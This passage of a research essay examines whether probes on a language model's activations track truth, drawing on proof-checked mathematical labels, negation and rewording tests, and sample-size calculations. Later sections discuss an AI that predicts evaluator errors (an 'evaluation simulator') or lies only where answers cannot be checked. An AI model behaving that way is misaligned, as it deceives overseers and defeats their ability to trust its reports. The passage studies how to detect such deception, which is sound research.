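In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed word problems with political claims that have no right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted a probe to give confident scores to the word problems and middling scores to the political claims. Their measure is half the variance of the word-problem scores, divided by the variance of the scores in an equal mix of both. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If the averages are equal and the political scores have a tenth of the variance, the result is 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

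With Llama 3.1 70B, several methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the word problems, but none reached 60% on this measure. Their scores were about as confident on politics as on arithmetic. Contrast-consistent search learned to tell the two collections apart. The researchers admit that the mixture is unrealistic, and an open conjecture, unlike a political claim, has a truth value. Still, the result suggests that a confident score on Goldbach's conjecture is weak evidence that the model has any information that settles it.

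If anything, these tests overstate how well the label-free methods work, because Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the layer and to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". They also tried averaging many probes and combining label-free training with easy labelled examples, which helped in some cases but not reliably. A researcher without labels wouldn't notice the failure, which is the strongest practical reason to obtain even a few proof-checked labels.

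### Negated statements

A proof labels a statement true and its negation false, so half of the sentences in a proof-labelled set may be negations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that early probes trained on affirmative sentences didn't generalize to negated ones. Around the same time, Marks and Tegmark reported that truth directions generalize across topics and sentence structures, but they examined only factual sentences, at particular layers.

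Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether failures on negated statements come from the probes or from the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four each with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models.

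Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also compared the models using a single layer from each, and Poulis and colleagues have since shown how much the choice of layer matters.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10. It had learned whether the named city and country belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. Poulis and colleagues split the truth-related variation into a part that flips with negation and a part that doesn't. At layer 7 the flipping part accounted for about 38% and the stable part for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the stable part was larger. Probes from the middle layers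 handled negation well.

Bao and colleagues took their Llama-3.1-8B activations from layer 12. The choice of layer may partly explain their two failures with that model, although Poulis and colleagues tested negation only on cities.

A probe that is consistently wrong about negated statements is easy to mistake for a useless one. Suppose a probe is tested on 100 mathematical statements and their negations, and it is right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one. It scores 100 out of 200, the same as guessing. A researcher who saw only the total would conclude that the activations contain no information about truth, and one who looked only at the affirmative sentences would think the probe perfect. Reporting accuracy separately for affirmative and negated sentences reveals the problem, and trying several layers may solve it.

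Mathematical negation is also harder than "is not in", because it often changes "every" to "some". None of these experiments tested sentences with such quantifiers. The closest is Bao and colleagues' test of sentences that join two facts with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe generalized from simple statements to these sentences. They did better with "and" than with "or" on three of the topics.

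### Unfamiliar wording

If a probe reads the meaning of a statement, rewording the statement shouldn't change the probe's output. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with more than 2,000 probes on ten models. They introduced typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. They measured how unfamiliar the new text was to the model by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8.

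The probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest set of factual statements, and their scores fell steadily as perplexity rose. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and occurred even on questions the model had answered correctly. When the researchers asked the model itself whether a statement was true, its scores also fell, and faster than the probes' did.

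Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each reworded set, so the decline isn't only due to testing probes on text unlike their training data. They conclude that the model's internal separation of true from false statements breaks down. But part of the decline may come from automatic translation and rearrangement, which can garble a sentence and make its label wrong. Negation also doesn't belong with the other changes, because it reverses a statement's truth value.

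Mathematical statements are prone to this problem. Lean code with project-specific definitions is unlike most text, and so are conjectures about obscure integer sequences. False statements made by altering a famous theorem are less familiar than the theorem, so the signal may be weaker on the false half of the set. To check, a researcher can compute the model's perplexity on each labelled statement and compare the probe's accuracy on the statements with the lowest and highest perplexity.

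Systems that write proofs are similarly sensitive to wording. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) wrote 5 to 15 versions of each of the 488 problems in miniF2F, each with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the original. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 78.4% of the validation problems in their original form and 71.1% after a random rewording. On the test problems the drop was smaller, from 61.7% to 59.7%. In several cases the prover failed 64 times on the original but proved a reworded version in 8 of 16 attempts, or in all 16.

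The study measured proofs rather than activations, but it is relevant to labels. Whether a statement gets a label depends partly on its phrasing, and dividing the attempts among several versions helps. The same prover solved 68.8% of the test problems when it divided 64 attempts among eight versions, and 66.8% when it used them all on the original.

The rewritten problems could also test probes without any true/false labels. Lean has certified that the versions of a problem are equivalent, so a truth probe must classify them all the same way. If a probe classifies "n² + n is even for every n" as true and "2 divides n(n + 1) for every n" as false, it is wrong about one of them. Passing this test wouldn't show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe for what people believe could also pass.

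### What a failed probe would mean

If a candidate does no better than chance on 300 proof-checked statements, it may track something other than truth, but the experiments above make other explanations plausible.

A probe may fail on a mathematical statement because the model doesn't represent whether the statement is true. Zhi-Wei Sun's conjecture about 2^k − k fails at n = 550,172, but there is no reason to expect a model that hasn't read about the counterexample to represent the conjecture as false. To check for this problem, researchers can let the model reason at length or search for a proof. If it still can't settle the statement, they can't judge the probe by its failure on that statement.

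The model may be able to work out whether a statement is true, but not while reading it. It processes each token with a fixed number of layers, and in Vompa and Tammet's puzzles, longer chains of steps needed more layers. On an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, their models needed as many as 128 layers to answer six-step problems directly as accurately as when they wrote out the steps. A proof of an open conjecture can take thousands of steps. The researcher could probe the model after it has written out its reasoning, but the probe may then only detect the conclusion the model has just written.

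The information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A more flexible probe can look for it, but that probe may work out what is true instead of reading it from the model. Bao and colleagues controlled for this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Their four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This control isn't conclusive for very flexible probes. Vompa and Tammet cite a proof that arbitrary non-linear methods can match any network to any algorithm, even when the network can't do the task.

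When a candidate probe fails, fitting a new probe to some of the proof-checked labels and testing it on the rest can help explain why. If the new probe succeeds, the activations contain a linear truth signal that the candidate missed. If the new probe also fails, the test gives no grounds for rejecting the candidate, though the new probe may have failed only because it had too few examples. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 200 statements, even a random one, without learning anything general.

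Easier training examples may therefore work better. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding one-operation equations to the test set also helps check the setup, since a probe that fails on 37 + 15 = 52 as well as on open conjectures probably uses the wrong layer or prompt.

Before any of these experiments, researchers disagreed about how simple the truth signal would be. Burns argued in 2022 that truth should remain easy to read out even from a model that has information people lack. Burns expected future models to represent truth much as models at the time represented whether a text was positive or negative in tone.

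Another researcher replied that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether a method uses labels. If truth lies along a single direction, a probe that reports it is much simpler than one that works out which answer would look right to people. A preference for simple probes would then select the one that reports the truth, with or without labels. The researcher was less sure why a claim that no human understands would have such a simple representation. If reporting the truth is instead no simpler to decode than giving whatever answer scores best in training, a search for simple probes would not favor truth.

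Burns put the chance of a simple representation at 75–80%, but much of that probability depended on being able to prompt or adjust the model to produce one. The reply also considered a simple representation more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level, and called testing this a priority.

Later evidence partly supports both Burns and the reply. Probes handle negation better in stronger models, and a truth direction learned from one-step arithmetic carries over to geography, as Burns would have expected. The failures on multi-step arithmetic fit the doubt in the reply, because the model has to work out those answers rather than recall them. Haller and colleagues also found signs that larger Llama models are more sensitive to unfamiliar wording, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that truth becomes simpler to read as models grow.

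These probing experiments don't test the case under debate. The largest model in them has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and people could check every statement used. Newer models have refuted conjectures that specialists believed. Probing such a model on those conjectures, without giving it the refutations, would show whether its activations indicate that they are false before it starts writing a proof.

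## How many proof-checked labels does it take to pick the right candidate?

A few dozen well-chosen labels are enough to pick a truth probe from a list of eight candidates, even if one label in ten is wrong. The choice of statements matters more than their number, because a label helps only where the candidates disagree. For example, the candidates "true" and "what people believe" both classify "n² + n is even for every n" as true, so even ten thousand labels like that one would not help choose between them.

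A statement discriminates between two candidates if they give different answers to it. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime separates truth from "what someone would conclude after trying twenty cases", but not from what people believe, because mathematicians know the counterexample.

Running a probe takes far less compute than searching for a proof, so researchers can look for statements on which two candidate probes disagree before they have any labels. Suppose two candidates disagree on 5% of statements and a prover resolves 30% of the statements it is given. To obtain 21 labels that discriminate between the candidates, a researcher would run both on 1,400 statements, then run the prover only on the 70 where they disagree.

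Choosing statements on which the candidates disagree can also select for label errors, because a garbled or ambiguous sentence is likely both to make the candidates disagree and to be badly translated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the candidates disagree on 60 statements. If 20 of the wrong labels fall among those 60, the error rate on the statements that distinguish the candidates is 33%, compared with 5% overall.

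### The calculation

Take a candidate that tracks truth perfectly, a rival, and n statements on which they differ. Each label matches exactly one of them. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, it matches the rival with probability η. The researcher picks the candidate that matches more labels, so the rival can win only if at least half of the labels are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, gives

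P(rival wins) ≤ exp(−2n(½ − η)²).

With K candidates, the right one has K − 1 rivals, and the chance that any of them wins is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep that sum below δ, each pair needs

n ≥ ln((K − 1)/δ) / (2(½ − η)²)

discriminating statements. For eight candidates and a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is ln 700 ≈ 6.55. At 10% noise the denominator is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, so n is 20.5, which rounds up to 21.

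| Candidates | Label noise | Statements per pair, from the formula | Statements per pair, from exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 21 | 9 |
| 8 | 20% | 37 | 21 |
| 8 | 30% | 82 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 10% | 37 | 19 |

The formula is conservative because it uses Hoeffding's bound, which is larger than the exact chance that at least half of n labels are wrong. The last column uses that exact chance.

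Going from 8 candidates (three bits) to 1,024 (ten bits) adds only 16 statements to the formula's total, because the total grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This supports Burns's guess that ten remaining bits would be little worse than three. Noise matters more, since raising it from 10% to 30% multiplies the total by four.

These counts are per pair, but one statement can count toward several pairs because it splits the whole list of candidates into two groups. If every statement splits eight candidates evenly, and the splits vary, about 37 statements are enough to separate each pair 21 times. If every statement separates only one rival from the rest, the total is 7 × 21 = 147.

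A researcher who looks at the labels one at a time can often stop sooner. At 10% noise, each label that favours a candidate multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If two candidates seemed equally plausible at the start, a lead of three labels therefore puts the odds at 729 to 1 for the leader. Reaching that lead takes fewer than four discriminating statements on average.

All of this assumes that the right candidate makes no errors, which the experiments on arithmetic and reworded statements make doubtful. Suppose it is right on 80% of the discriminating statements and the rival is right on the other 20%. With 10% label noise, a label matches the better candidate with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The effective noise is then 26%, which raises the formula's count for eight candidates from 21 labels to 57.

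### Shared errors and missing candidates

The formula also assumes that label errors are independent. Suppose 21 labels come in three groups of seven, and each group relies on a custom definition with a 10% chance of being wrong, which would spoil all seven labels. The rival wins if at least two of the three definitions are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. For 21 independent labels, the formula gives at most 0.12%. Labels from the same translator, library or proof assistant version can share errors. For example, the Lean bug behind the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to Trail of Bits. A labeller who had permitted `native_decide` could have collected many bad labels from that one bug.

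One-sided errors, which favour a rival, are worse than clustered ones. If 60% of the labels on 100 discriminating statements are wrong, the right candidate has at most a 14% chance of being picked.

The comparison produces a winner even when no candidate tracks truth, though a low score for the winner is some evidence of this. At 10% noise, a perfect truth probe should match about 19 of 21 labels, and it would match 14 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. A winner with 14 matches is therefore probably either the wrong feature or a truth probe that works poorly on such statements. A high score doesn't prove that the winner tracks truth, since a candidate that tracks the beliefs of someone who consults Lean would match just as many labels.

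### Conjectures that failed unexpectedly

In 2026 research mathematics supplied several statements that people had got wrong, the kind that can separate truth from common belief.

The best documented case is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitable grid gives slightly more than n such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so experiments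 with small sets of points would hardly have revealed that the conjecture was false.

In the same paper, Noga Alon says that mathematicians commonly believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving it. Timothy Gowers says there that he had thought about the problem a little but never considered a disproof. The conjecture implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about the number of different distances among n points. Mathematicians had settled that one, so Gowers expected a proof of the stronger conjecture to follow eventually. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that this shared belief had probably held people back. Erdős himself left some room for doubt, offering $300 in 1982 for a proof or a disproof.

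The mathematicians checked this disproof by reading it. A researcher would want a Lean version before using it as a trusted label.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis already has a proof-checked label. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which runs in time about 2 to the power n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0. OpenAI's Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound.

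SETH, a stronger hypothesis, implies this one, so it is also false. Many people relied on both statements, but they share one proof and one set of definitions, so they should count as one label in the calculation above.

A researcher also needs evidence of what people believed before the result, because a conjecture alone is weak evidence that many people expected the statement to be true. Opinions recorded with a date are better evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old note that calls two other hardness conjectures widely believed. One is that no algorithm can decide in far fewer than n² steps whether three of n given integers add up to zero. The note's first reason is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, with the caveat that this is not mathematical evidence.

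The other surprises include Erdős's 1931 conjecture on sets with distinct subset sums and a suspicion he shared with two colleagues about nearly two-colourable graphs. GPT-6 Astra disproved both in Lean. Probably only a few specialists had a view on the second, so a feature that tracks "what people believe" may not clearly mark it as true or false.

All of these results are disproofs. If a researcher used the conjectures as originally stated, every label would be "false", and a candidate that output "false" for any bold conjecture would get a perfect score. The researcher can avoid this by stating half of the results as true claims. For example, "Some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n))" is true, though until October most specialists would probably have called it false.

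### Labels that expire

Once a model has trained on reports that a statement was disproved, the statement no longer helps tell "true" from "what people believe", because both give the same answer.

This happens at a different time for each model. Training data up to June 2026 may cover the unit distance result from May, but not any solution to the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, which all came later. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that later comparisons could leave out any conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff, and a researcher choosing probes could do the same. The label can be ready very early. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that the proof of the Jacobian counterexample had passed Lean's check by the time he woke up.

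Filtering by date favours older models because they won't have read that the conjecture is false, but an older model may also be unable to work that out. Then neither of its candidates would give the right answer, and the label would be little help in deciding which one tracks truth.

At least one model has come close to solving the unit distance problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs a model through many rounds of exploration and carries partial results forward. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds, with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution. This shows that the model could work towards the answer over a long search, but not that its activations encode the answer while it reads the one-sentence conjecture.

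New statements that distinguish the candidates may also become harder to find. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, expect that people will find it increasingly hard to write questions that separate strong models and to supply reliable answers. They think formal verification helps, but that someone still has to confirm that the question is well specified. Provers that look for disproofs of popular conjectures could ease part of this shortage, since the conjectures already exist.

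### Train, choose or test

A researcher with 300 trusted labels can fit a new probe to them, use them to choose among probes found without labels, or hold them back to test a finished probe.

Fitting a new probe works even if no candidate on the list tracks truth. But it needs more labels than the other uses, because 300 can't determine a probe's thousands of weights, and the probe may learn a cue in the wording instead. Choosing from a list limits the harm from misleading labels, because they can only lead to a direction that the search had already found for other reasons.

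The researcher who replied to Burns in 2022 argued that adding any available labels to the training can only make a method more likely to work, but that one should assume a method has overfitted if it performs well only with the labels. The researcher left open whether to find probes by consistency and check them with labels, or to train on labels and check for consistency. Burns doubted that the second order would add much information. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems support this doubt, since probes for irrelevant properties are perfectly consistent too.

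Choosing a candidate takes far fewer labels, but those labels can't then give a fair estimate of its accuracy. Suppose 1,024 candidates all answer at random. On 37 labelled statements, the best of them will typically match about 28, or 76%, by luck. On 37 new statements, it would match about 18 or 19. The winner's score on the statements used to select it is therefore too high, and the excess grows with the number of candidates.

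Holding some labels back for a final test solves this. If the probe agrees with 90 of 100 unused labels, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The held-back labels stay useful only as long as the researcher doesn't change the probe after seeing the result, because the researcher would then be using them to choose the probe.

One-step arithmetic is easy to label in bulk, so it can be used for training. A few dozen statements on which the candidates disagree can be used to pick a candidate. The most recent surprising results should be saved for the test, since they are the hardest to replace and the model is least likely to have read about them.

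### Burns's choice without labels

Burns hoped to make the choice without labels. If the search has narrowed the candidates to "what a human would say" and "what the model believes", the researcher can test both on questions that the model can answer but no human can. The first should output roughly 50/50, since a human would not know, and the second should answer confidently, so the researcher rejects the unsure one.

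This requires no proofs or translations, and it could work on subjects that have no proofs. But it relies on people being unsure when they don't know the answer, and the unit distance conjecture shows how that can fail. Nobody could answer the question in 2025, yet Gowers had thought it quite unlikely that the conjecture was false, and he believes most others agreed. A feature that represented human opinion would have given a confident answer, so Burns's rule would not have rejected it. A checked disproof would show that the feature's answer was wrong.

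The rule could also reject the right candidate. If the model can't work out whether a statement is true while reading it, the truth candidate's output will be uncertain too. And a confident candidate may be uninformative, like the label-free probes that Canavan and colleagues tested on political claims.

Trusted labels could test the rule on questions that had divided people. One is the unique games conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Computer scientists long disagreed about whether it was true. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists it among the problems that OpenAI's October papers settled, with a proof formalized in Lean. If the more confident candidate also gives the right answers on a few dozen questions like this, there is more reason to trust the rule on questions without labels.

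Burns considered a candidate that is harder to rule out, a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a feature could match every proof-checked label and differ from the truth only where nobody can check. Burns suggested that a system has to keep track of when it is lying, so it should be easier to predict where the two features disagree from the activations behind the lying answers than from those behind the honest ones. Burns only sketched this idea and did not test it.

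### Correct feedback can still fail

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the same worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs on questions its developers can't check. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer. Truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information.

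Suppose an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. A system can earn this reward by being honest or by predicting what the evaluator will accept. A system that predicts the evaluator is called an evaluation simulator. For example, a model might judge whether code is correct, with an engineer as the evaluator. An honest model and a simulator give the same answers when the engineer's judgment is right, but they differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

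The paper proves two results about this choice:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, then every fully capable system is a simulator, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward than being honest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the training may produce a simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.

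The second result holds because the honest system and the simulator both give correct answers during training and earn full reward. A method that uses only the answers can't distinguish them, and the question on which they differ is outside the training set. Correct labels on easy questions therefore can't guarantee honesty on hard ones. The theorem shows only that a simulator may result, and it gives no probability. If training favours honest systems, perhaps because they are simpler, the outcome may still be good, but it isn't guaranteed.

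The theorems don't formally cover choosing a probe, because they concern training methods that depend only on a system's behaviour, whereas a probe reads activations and leaves the model unchanged. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. But the reasoning behind the second theorem still applies. If two candidates agree on every labelled statement, no rule that uses only their answers to those statements can choose between them, however many labels there are.

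Conjectures that were unexpectedly disproved help, because a human evaluator would have got them wrong while the proof checker gets them right. They can rule out a candidate that predicts human judgment, but not one that predicts the outcome of the labelling process, including any errors that follow a pattern. The paper likewise says that random mistakes may still leave a system with an incentive to be honest, while predictable ones can reward dishonesty.

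The paper's theorems also don't fit mathematics well, because the paper assumes that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world and explicitly sets aside differences in mathematical skill or computing power. A perfect reasoner who accepted Lean's axioms would already know every theorem that follows from them. The paper's theorems therefore don't cover the interesting case for proof-checked labels, where a model and its users accept the same axioms but differ in how far they can reason from them.

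### From mathematics to other claims

The guarantee from the sample-size formula applies only to statements like the ones a researcher labelled. If those are all mathematical, the guarantee supports trusting the winning candidate on mathematics, but no number of additional theorems would extend it to medicine or politics.

Some evidence suggests that the choice would carry over anyway. The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step equations also separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. Burns's argument supports this too. A model keeps features that help it predict text, and a single truth feature that works across subjects is probably more useful than a separate one for each.

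On the other hand, a model could represent mathematical correctness separately from other kinds of truth, since mathematical text has its own vocabulary and its own signs of error. The candidate picked with proof-checked labels would then detect false mathematics well but not false claims about whether a drug works. A feature could also follow the truth where proofs exist and expert opinion elsewhere, and labels from a proof assistant could not distinguish it from a feature that follows the truth everywhere.

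A researcher can test part of this inference outside mathematics by choosing a probe on proof-checked statements, then running it and the other candidates on questions that people tend to get wrong and that a record later settles. One example is Wen and colleagues' task of telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. If the chosen probe also did better than the other candidates there and on several other such tasks, the inference would be much stronger. It would still be an inference for questions that no record will ever settle.
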